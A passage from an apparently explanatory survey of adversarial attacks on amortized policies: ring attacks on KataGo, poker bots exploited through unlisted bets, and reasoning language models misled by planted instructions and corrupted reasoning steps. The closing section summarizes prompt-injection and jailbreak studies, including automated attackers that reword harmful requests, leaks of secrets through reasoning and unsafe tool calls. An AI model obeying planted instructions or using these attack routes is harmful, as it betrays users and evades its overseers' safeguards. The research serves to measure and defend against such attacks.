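Its rings contained bamboo joints, a standard shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The joint normally cannot be cut, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other. After surrounding the ring, the adversary threatened to cut a joint. The victim connected it, as a player normally would, which filled one of the ring's last liberties. The adversary then captured the whole ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing some of the many stones the adversary had left open to immediate capture.

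Another adversary, trained further from the original one, won 91% of games at 512 visits after only 211 more GPU-days. It began each game by passing several times. *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these attacks, notes that a default KataGo setting stopped the victim from passing in reply, even though a pass would have won the game at once when the victim was White. Switching the setting off defeats this adversary, but the researchers expect that training with it off would have produced a different one.

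More search protected the ninth victim well against these two new adversaries. At 4,096 visits, the one that used bamboo joints won 4% of games and the one that passed won 5%, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the original KataGo with the same amount of search. Repeated retraining had therefore made a strong attack harder to find, at least for an attacker who began without the earlier victims.

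But a failed attack is poor evidence of safety. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly once their victims used 16 or more visits, so anyone who had stopped the experiment after one of those rounds might have called the victim robust. The ninth adversary later beat all three victims at 4,096 visits. Nobody can tell from a flat training curve whether an adversary is about to improve, either. The original adversary had improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against extensive search.

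### Changing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. If convolution caused the miscounting that Wu suspected, a transformer might evaluate rings correctly without special training.

Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it matches the best human players with 32,768 visits a move and is slightly stronger than them with 65,536. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the third after misplaying a notoriously complicated opening. Its training had not included the opening positions that KataGo's developers added to fix the same weakness.

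The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the transformer at that level by hand and found it the easiest of his targets to beat.

The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to reason about a ring that spans much of the board. But it also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board that the researchers set up by hand. Black was winning, yet at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. They concede that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

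For comparison, they also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

A mixture of the two designs has done better in a more limited test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) introduces ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues trained a ten-block version and an ordinary convolutional network of the same depth on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and ResTNet in 23.9%.

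ResTNet also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning the ring, and in a separate test it judged 80% of ladders correctly, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. The design therefore seems to help with patterns that stretch across the board. But ResTNet still lost nearly a quarter of its games to a known attack, which is a high rate, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested had also looked good against older attacks.

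Convolution apparently is not the only cause of the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. But Ju and colleagues' networks learned from human games, not self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from positions with rings. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than who played the games.

### What the attacks and defences cost

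Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a policy's robustness by the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats it with a given probability, when the opponent uses no more computing per move than the policy does. For a win rate of 50%, this can't exceed the computing used to train the policy, because an attacker could repeat the training and get an equal opponent. If the amount is much lower, training an opponent to exploit the policy takes less computing than training one to match it.

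The table compares the main attacks. The fourth column shows an adversary's total training, starting from random weights, as a share of its victim's total training. The last column shows only the training added after the adversary's starting version, in GPU-days.

| Victim and attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's training | Added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023: original attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
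| KataGo, December 2023: gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% | 1,697 |
| KataGo, December 2023: narrow ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024: larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 293 |
| Ninth victim: ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 1,005 |
| Ninth victim: fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% | 1,237 |
| Vision transformer: original attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 409 |

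The transformer is the exception, because its adversary took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer did, and the added training alone took almost three quarters as much as training the transformer. The experiment is good evidence that transformers can share the weakness, but it does not show that they can be attacked with little compute.

The percentages for KataGo are also a poor guide to how much compute its patch took, since nearly all of its training was ordinary self-play. The nine-round experiment allows a more direct comparison because Tseng and colleagues recorded the compute each side used. Training the victims took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim needed 8 GPU-days and the adversary 1,195, although the researchers think a better choice of opponents would have saved about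 420 of those.

Training a victim to beat a known attack takes very little compute, but a developer who wants to repair weaknesses before anyone else finds them must also search for the attacks. The adversaries from the first eight rounds took 4,109 GPU-days to train, which brought the total for producing the ninth victim to 4,391, not counting the original KataGo network and adversary. The fresh adversary that then won 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days, including its starting version, or about a third of the compute used for the defence.

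This comparison depends heavily on how much search the victim uses. Moving the fresh adversary from 256 victim visits to 1,024 took slightly more than four times as much computing, mainly because each training game required more computation. The fresh adversary never reached a high win rate at 4,096 visits. Only the adversary that had taken part in all nine rounds beat the ninth victim at very high levels of search.

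The computing power needed to find attacks also limits the defence. Tseng and colleagues stopped after nine rounds because they ran out of it, and some of the middle rounds gave the victim only weak adversaries to learn from. They suggest looking for ways to generate a wide range of attacks with less computing, so that a victim could train against many more of them. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning after release, so that an adversary would no longer face a fixed target.

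### How many kinds of ring there are

Wu does not attach much importance to the particular rings each adversary built. He points out that cyclic fights can differ in many ways. The ring may be large or small, and solidly or loosely connected. It may have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and may contain a ring of its own. The ring may also be in a race with a group outside it, where the first to run out of liberties is captured. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations, and many of these features have more than two.

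An adversary that has found one combination that works gains little by looking for others, so Wu expects each adversary to find one or two weaknesses more or less by chance and miss the rest. This fits the history of KataGo's patch. Training on each new set of positions stopped the attack they came from, but a slightly different ring then worked.

Ordinary fights in Go vary just as much, and some are too complicated even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime. Self-play covers ordinary fights reasonably well, but Wu thinks too little of what KataGo learns from them carries over to the much rarer rings.

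Training on one set of rings protected KataGo against some others, but not reliably. The narrow attack developed against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the ninth victim, which had not trained on it. Over the nine rounds, the victims improved steadily against this attack until about the fourth round and then stopped improving. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without any training against it.

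A person needs far fewer examples to learn to defend against these attacks. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur who took over at the right moment could do so virtually every time. They call a policy human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could step in and consistently get a much better result. None of the retrained programs met that standard, although all play ordinary Go better than nearly any human.

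### KataGo's newer networks

The May 2024 network was the last that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but testing them would have required merging a new version of the program into the researchers' modified code.

KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports the release of a transformer-based design that was available by August 2026. The company says its analysis became significantly stronger at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It has a commercial interest in this claim, and the notice doesn't mention rings.

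Nobody appears to have published a test of these transformer networks against cyclic attacks. The earlier results are mixed. A pure transformer still lost to a retrained adversary, while ResTNet's mixed design reduced losses to the original one. KataGo's networks may also benefit from years of training on rings, which neither of those programs had. A match against the published adversaries would show little, because KataGo had already learned to beat several of them by May 2024. A meaningful test would require training a new adversary against the current network, with enough computing to find a ring that KataGo has not yet learned to evaluate.

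## No-limit poker programs and bets missing from the precomputed strategy

Designers of no-limit poker programs leave gaps in the precomputed strategy on purpose, whereas KataGo's developers left large rings out of its training unintentionally. Poker players can bet almost any number of chips, so designers cannot precompute a response to every bet. They precompute responses to a few bet sizes, and an opponent can leave the precomputed strategy by betting a different amount.

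### Solving a smaller game

Researchers usually test poker programs on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. In the researchers' version, the big blind is 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000.

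*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) puts the size of no-limit hold'em at 10^161 decision points, compared with 10^13 for limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. Designers therefore solve a smaller version of the game. They treat similar hands as identical and allow only a handful of bet sizes, usually fractions or multiples of the pot.

The standard way to solve the smaller game is counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and records each action's regret, which is how much better it would have done by taking that action in the past. It then chooses actions with high regret more often. Over many hands, its average strategy approaches perfect play in the smaller game. This average strategy, called the blueprint, is a simple amortized policy, because playing a hand takes little more than looking up probabilities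 in a table.

When an opponent made a bet that wasn't in the table, programs traditionally treated it as a nearby listed size, a method called translation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of an auction program that responds to a bid of $150 as if it were $200.

### A bet of 140 into a pot of 100

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last betting round, the program's precomputed strategy covers only bets of 100 and 200, and the opponent bets 140. For simplicity, suppose also that the opponent's hand is either unbeatable or worthless, and that the program's hand beats only a worthless one.

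The program should call just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by bluffing (betting with a worthless hand). If the program calls with probability c, a bluff of b chips into a pot of P wins P with probability 1 − c and loses b with probability c. The bluff breaks even when (1 − c)P = cb, so c = P / (P + b). With a pot of 100, the program should call 50% of the time against a bet of 100, 41.7% against 140 and 33.3% against 200.

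If the program rounds 140 down to 100, it calls half the time, which is too often. The opponent can then bet 140 only with unbeatable hands, each of which earns 100 + 0.5 · 140 = 170 chips on average, compared with 158.3 against the right calling rate. If the program rounds up to 200, it calls only a third of the time. A bluff of 140 then earns (2/3) · 100 − (1/3) · 140 = 20 chips on average, so the opponent can profitably bet with every worthless hand.

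Rounding also makes the program miscalculate how often it must win for a call to break even. Calling a bet of 140 chips to win 240 requires winning at least 140/380 = 36.8% of the time. For a bet of 100, the threshold would be 33.3%. If the program treats the bet as 100 and calls with a hand that wins 35% of the time, it loses 7 chips on average.

Many programs choose at random between the two neighbouring sizes. Treating the bet as 100 half the time and as 200 the other half gives a calling rate of 41.7%, which happens to be exactly right here. But in earlier rounds, betting continues after a call, and the program would play on from a table entry for a pot of 300 or 500 chips when the real pot held 380.

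### Measuring the losses with local best response

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) developed a method called local best response to find out how badly such programs can lose. The method requires little computation and no training. It plays ordinary hands against a program and can look up what the program would do with any private cards.

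There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Local best response first assigns equal probability to every pair that the visible cards allow. After each action by the victim, it multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the victim would take that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the exact distribution of the victim's cards, which a human opponent could only guess.

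Local best response then picks its own action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. When it has no bet to match, the estimated gain from betting a chips is

f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a],

where P is the pot, f is the probability that the victim folds and w is the chance of winning against the hands that call. For the bluff of 140 against a program that rounds up, f is 2/3 and w is 0, which gives the same 20 chips as before. Because local best response plays legal poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

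Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, before their deadline. They also built a program, Full Cards, that distinguishes every hand but includes only two bets, the size of the pot and all-in (all of a player's remaining chips). The table gives the winnings of local best response in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Local best response could bet only in the last two rounds because it did worse when it could also bet early.

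| Victim | Fold and call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand. Each of the four competition programs can lose more than four times that much, although fewer than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three programs in the 2016 competition.

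These losses come mainly from the grouping of cards, which makes the program play different hands identically, rather than from unlisted bets. Against the 2014 version of Hyperborean, local best response won 4,789 mbb using only the bet sizes on the program's list, about the same as with all 56 sizes.

Full Cards isolates the effect of bet sizes. Even a true best response wins only 90 mbb against it when limited to the listed bets. With 56 sizes available, local best response won 2,403 mbb, more than three times what a player would lose by folding every hand. Random rounding reduced this to 1,981 mbb. Local best response could win 1,849 mbb using only the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

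### Why a poker program cannot search from the current position alone

An obvious remedy, called re-solving, is to calculate a new strategy for the rest of the hand when the opponent makes a bet missing from the precomputed strategy. Unlike a chess program, which can search from the current position alone, a poker program has to consider earlier play, because the opponent's cards are hidden and which cards are likely depends on what else the opponent could have done earlier in the hand.

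Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a small game. Player A sees how a coin lands and player B does not. A can sell the coin, which gains 0.50 if it landed heads and loses 0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise B guesses how it landed, and A loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong. B's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. A then averages 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as from selling. If the two selling prices were swapped, B should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same.

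Suppose B has an imperfect blueprint, under which B guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives A a win. A's best response is to sell heads and keep tails, letting B guess, for an average of 0.50. Suppose the blueprint also predicts that A will keep three quarters of the heads and half of the tails, so 60% of the coins B has to guess would be heads. Many earlier poker programs re-solved on the assumption that the opponent followed such a prediction. If B did the same, it would always guess heads. A could then sell every heads and keep every tails for an average of 0.75, leaving B worse off than under the blueprint.

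### What makes re-solving safe

Safe re-solving adds an imaginary choice for A at the start of the new calculation. A can go on to the guess or take a fixed payoff equal to the most A could earn from the guess against the blueprint. This payoff is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. B can always limit A to these amounts by following the blueprint, so an exact solution never gives A more in either case.

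More generally, let V_old(h) be the most an opponent with hidden hand h can earn in the rest of the game against the blueprint, and V_new(h) the most against the new strategy. Safe re-solving requires

V_new(h) ≤ V_old(h) for every h.

The new strategy is then no more exploitable than the blueprint, whatever the opponent did earlier. In the coin game, if B never forfeits, the condition limits B to guessing heads between 50% and 75% of the time. A's average over the whole game falls to between 0.25 and 0.50.

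This is too cautious because it excludes B's best rate of 25%. Brown and Sandholm therefore account for what the opponent gave up earlier. A could have sold heads for 0.50, so when A has heads, B can let A earn up to 0.50 from the guess without making heads more valuable overall. This looser limit allows the 25% rate.

The guarantee needs another change for unlisted bets, because the blueprint contains no strategy for what follows them. Brown and Sandholm set the imaginary payment to an estimate of what the opponent could have earned with the best listed action, so that the opponent should gain nothing by choosing an unlisted bet. If each estimate is off by at most Δ, the overall exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing only the re-solved parts of the strategy. The exploitability could therefore be higher than the blueprint's.

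They tested this in a two-round version of no-limit hold'em small enough for exact calculation. The opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the program's list omitted the three-quarter bet. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb with a leading method of random rounding and 119 mbb with the best version of safe re-solving. Unsafe re-solving did nearly as well, at 148 mbb, but it is erratic. In another test, where the program simplified the game only by grouping cards, unsafe re-solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while the best of the safer methods lowered it to about 9.

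### Libratus and the four professionals

*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, the first program to beat top human specialists at the game. Libratus plays the first two betting rounds from a blueprint that distinguishes every hand and lists many bet sizes. When the third round begins, it solves the rest of the hand afresh, and from then on it calculates a new response to every unlisted bet. It also changes its own bet sizes by up to 8% from one hand to the next, so opponents have to keep adjusting.

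In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually still treated an unlisted bet as a nearby listed size. To reduce the resulting errors, a third part of the program extended the blueprint overnight. At the end of each day of a match, it chose three bet sizes based on how often opponents had used them in the first round and how far they were from a listed size. It then computed strategies for them and added those that were ready by morning. Unlike the frozen victim programs in Go, Libratus could therefore close a gap soon after opponents began to exploit it.

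In January 2017, Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. The professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days and shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus beat all four individually and won overall by 147 mbb per hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin.

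The match alone does not show how much re-solving contributed. Brown and Sandholm also played Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the competition winner that Lisý and Bowling had been unable to test. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb, within the margin of error, while the version with re-solving won by 63 mbb. Libratus still won by 59 mbb when it used only bet sizes on its opponent's list. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better play in general, not from bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to round.

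Libratus used its opponents' bets only to decide which gaps in its precomputed strategy to fill. It did not try to exploit their mistakes, because departing from equilibrium play to exploit someone usually creates a new weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) train an agent that adapts to its opponent using the hands they have already played. In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand against deliberately flawed players, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent trained only through league play. It also did well against flawed players it had not met in training, and Murgoci and colleagues report no loss of performance against equilibrium play.

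An adaptive agent of this kind could find a weakness during a session, without the long training that the Go adversaries needed for each new victim. So far the evidence comes from Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker, against opponents that were built to be beatable and never changed their strategy. It doesn't cover Libratus or how a program handles bets missing from its precomputed strategy.

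### DeepStack, which re-solves at every decision

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that plays without a precomputed strategy. The program re-solves the game each time it has to act, uses the result for one action and discards it. Between decisions, it keeps the probabilities of its own possible hands, given how it has played, and a limit on what the opponent can expect to win with each hand. Neither has to change when the opponent bets, so the program doesn't need to round an unusual bet and can start its next calculation from the actual pot.

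In the first two rounds, DeepStack cannot calculate to the end of the hand, so a neural network estimates the values of positions beyond the current round. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on about 11 million random situations. They chose the probabilities of the players' hands to cover anything that might come up during a calculation, including combinations that sensible play would never produce. The training situations do not depend on how DeepStack plays, as they would in self-play.

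DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 mbb per hand. Eleven of them finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of the eleven by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm note that these players were not specialists in the two-player game.

Local best response failed to find a weakness in DeepStack. In four tests with different sets of bets, it lost between 383 and 775 mbb per hand. It lost 602 in the test that concentrated on the second round, where DeepStack depends most on its network. Moravčík and colleagues do not claim that this proves the program flawless. Local best response can miss weaknesses, as it did when it used only the listed bets against Full Cards and lost 536 mbb, while a true best response would have won 90. But it had easily beaten every competition program, so exploiting DeepStack would take at least a more sophisticated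 method.

### Why search works better here than in Go

Search handles an unlisted bet more easily than a ring of stones in Go, because KataGo's network also misjudges the positions its search examines. A poker program can detect an unlisted bet at once, and the rules determine the size of the pot. KataGo has no comparable signal that it has reached a position it misjudges. Poker hands are also short enough that Libratus and DeepStack calculate to the end of the hand from the third betting round on. The cards settle who wins there, so the programs need no network to judge an unfinished hand.

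DeepStack's early rounds are more like Go. Moravčík and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is a limit on the network's error, T is the number of rounds of calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More calculation reduces the second term but leaves the first as it is. The limit ε also has to hold for every value the network returns, while the researchers measured its average accuracy on random situations. An opponent who could find the situations with the largest errors might do better than that average suggests.

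The proof also assumes that each calculation includes every legal bet. DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and all-in, which lets it act within seconds but means the guarantee no longer applies. If the opponent later bets a different amount, the next calculation starts from the correct pot, but DeepStack chose its earlier action without considering that bet.

Libratus has different weak points. It still rounds most unlisted bets in the first two rounds, and its first calculation on reaching the third round is unsafe because it assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* shows how to avoid the early rounding by re-solving from the start of the hand and looking only a limited distance ahead.

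## Reasoning models given misleading context

A language model is also an amortized policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and one pass through the network gives a probability for every possible token. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) treats writing an answer as a series of such decisions. In the kind of training the paper covers, the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

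A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which adds computation when it makes a decision, much as more visits do for KataGo. However, the same network writes both the steps and the answer, and the steps form a single sequence of text instead of a tree. The model can try an approach, find a problem and go back, but no fixed procedure makes it compare alternatives, and it usually has no rules for determining when a line of reasoning has failed.

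Other people often supply part of the text a reasoning model works from. A user may paste in a faulty solution, or a web page may contain planted instructions. When a model trains on problems with checkable answers, it normally continues from its own earlier steps, so it rarely encounters steps that someone has tampered with. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) tested 15 open-weight models by inserting misleading steps into their reasoning. It found that a short corrupted passage could make strong maths models fail on problems they had previously answered correctly, and that more capable models were sometimes more fragile.

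### Training a model to recover from planted errors

Li and colleagues developed a method called guided adversarial self-play (GASP), in which one network plays both a polluter, which corrupts part of a solution, and an agent, which has to reach the correct answer anyway. They trained only on problems that the original model had solved in all four attempts, so a wrong answer probably came from the corruption rather than the problem's difficulty.

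Each training example starts with a correct solution the model wrote. The method keeps the first 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the reasoning and gives the polluter roughly the next 10%. The polluter edits this passage so that it still reads naturally but contains a false statement, and the agent continues from there. The agent's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the polluter's is the reverse. Training alternates between five updates for the agent and five for the polluter.

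The agent learns by comparing 64 continuations of the same corrupted text and making the better ones more likely. If all 64 fail, none is better than the others, so the agent has no success to learn from. If each continuation recovers with probability p, a group of G continuations contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, which is only about 6% for p = 0.001 and G = 64.

To get more successes early on, Li and colleagues show the model the original and corrupted passages together and have it write a short correction. They then train it to produce that correction when it sees only the corrupted text. Corrections by GPT-5, a stronger model, helped less. Their analysis suggests this is because the gain from one training step is roughly proportional to the probability the model already gives the correction, and it gives its own corrections a higher probability than GPT-5's.

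The table shows the models' accuracy on corrupted solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It includes only problems that each model solved reliably without corruption. GPT-5 wrote the corrupted passages for this test.

| Model | Before training | Self-play without corrections | With GPT-5's corrections | With its own corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
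| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

On the full set of problems, accuracy under corruption rose from 7–10% to 79–86%. It reached only 23–40% when Li and colleagues never updated the polluter. They argue that an improving polluter gives the agent steadily harder practice. But accuracy reached 74–83% when the polluter was GPT-5, which was not updated during training either. The quality of the corruptions may therefore matter more than whether the polluter adapts, although the agent trained with GPT-5 had the advantage of practising on corruptions by the same model that wrote the test.

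The models also became much better at finding the first mistake in someone else's solution, which the training had not directly rewarded. They improved much less at correcting their own mistakes. When Li and colleagues showed the models their own wrong answers, the models corrected 6–11% of them after training, compared with 0–4% before. The models had failed these problems without any interference, so noticing a mistake may not have been enough to solve them.

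Li and colleagues did not freeze the finished models and train a new polluter against them. KataGo also learned to beat the attacks it trained on, but new adversaries then found other weaknesses. The high scores in the table are good evidence that the models can handle small false edits to maths solutions, but weaker evidence about how well they would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

### Longer reasoning against attacks

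*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning protects a model from attacks without any training against them. It varies how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason before answering.

In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. In other tasks, the model had to answer questions using web pages with planted instructions, follow explicit rules, refuse harmful requests or classify altered images. The attacks included long series of misleading examples and an automated attacker that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts.

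On tasks with a clear right answer, an attack of a given strength generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases its success rate approached zero. Sometimes the success rate rose before it fell. For example, when an attack was meant to make the model multiply its answer by seven, a model with very little time to reason could be misled into trying but fail to do the multiplication.

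Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies, without knowing how long it was reasoning. Longer reasoning made this harder. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning-length settings and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three. Attacks developed at other settings worked 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest.

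Longer reasoning helped least when the policy was ambiguous. The automated attacker could reword a harmful request until the model's answer no longer clearly broke the rules, and this worked within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's policies and the program that graded its answers, so these results may not show a failure of reasoning.

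An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One attack made o1-mini easier to mislead by getting it to reason less, though the attack worked less well on o1-preview. At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Alternatively, the most confusing attacks may cause both long reasoning and wrong answers.

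### When the intermediate steps matter

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in 12 smaller models with public weights. They cut the reasoning off at a set length or prompted the model to continue if it stopped too soon. As this length rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning also helped most models avoid revealing secrets contained in their instructions, but it made little difference to how they handled harmful requests.

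These results count only the final answer. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret has already leaked once it appears there, even if the model then decides to withhold it. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of revealing something unwanted, whatever came before. The probability of a leak within L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token independently has a 0.0001 chance of being unwanted, the chance that the reasoning contains at least one unwanted token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend experimentally. In tests with planted instructions, where they checked only the reasoning, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning contained nothing unwanted fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning lengthened. They note that this matters little if the attacker cares only about the final answer, but much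 more if the reasoning could reveal secrets or dangerous information.

Hiding the reasoning does not help if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. KataGo can examine a losing move in its search without playing it, but a model that uses outside tools while it reasons may take a harmful action before reconsidering. Wu and colleagues found that one model avoided unsafe tool calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because the tools were simulated.

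The two studies therefore mostly agree about final answers. Their main difference is that Zaremba and colleagues assume nothing harmful can happen before the model answers.

### Why training still limits what reasoning can do

More search helps KataGo less when its network misjudges the positions being searched. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) similarly hypothesizes that extra computation protects models that answer questions about images more when the components of the attacked input resemble their training data.

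McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that had received no training, light training or heavy training on maliciously altered images. The attacker could see each model's weights and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers added computation by repeating an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. With five repetitions, the number of steps the attacker needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no such training and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. When the attacker was restricted to smaller changes, the repetitions also seemed to help the lightly trained model.

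Repeating an instruction is a poor substitute for reasoning, so McDonald and colleagues also had the models reason step by step about 200 altered images. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% without the special training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training and from 62.0% to 73.0% with heavy training. Only the two larger gains met their standard for statistical significance. The three gains are similar, so this experiment alone only modestly supports the hypothesis.

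### Tests of models from 2026

Newer models resist planted instructions better, at least in their developers' tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives results for Anthropic's Claude models browsing the web with reasoning on and no extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested in May 2026. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5% with reasoning on and to zero with it off. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic later found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

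A low success rate on one attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker may be able to try again. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a broader test, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against the newer Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

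These models differ in many ways besides how they reason. *Safety Paradox* (2026) varied reasoning effort within the same models and found that increasing it protected OpenAI's models against one attack but gave inconsistent or even harmful results elsewhere. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressured nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

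Recovering from errors is difficult even without an attacker. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether AI agents could recover from errors during a task. Even with a repair plan, they recovered completely in only 72 of 1,437 runs (5%). GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate of any model on a single type of task, at 34%.

### No agreed best move

Exploitability has an exact meaning in Go and two-player poker because the rules determine who wins and perfect play has a definite value. It is almost as well defined for maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. But Zaremba and colleagues report that human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer to a risky request breaks a policy. Without an agreed best response, an attack's measured success depends partly on who grades the answers.

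The attacker also has far more options. A Go player can choose from at most 361 points or pass, whereas text can contain almost anything. The usual way to train against attacks is to minimize

E[max_{t∈T} L(f(t(x)), y)],

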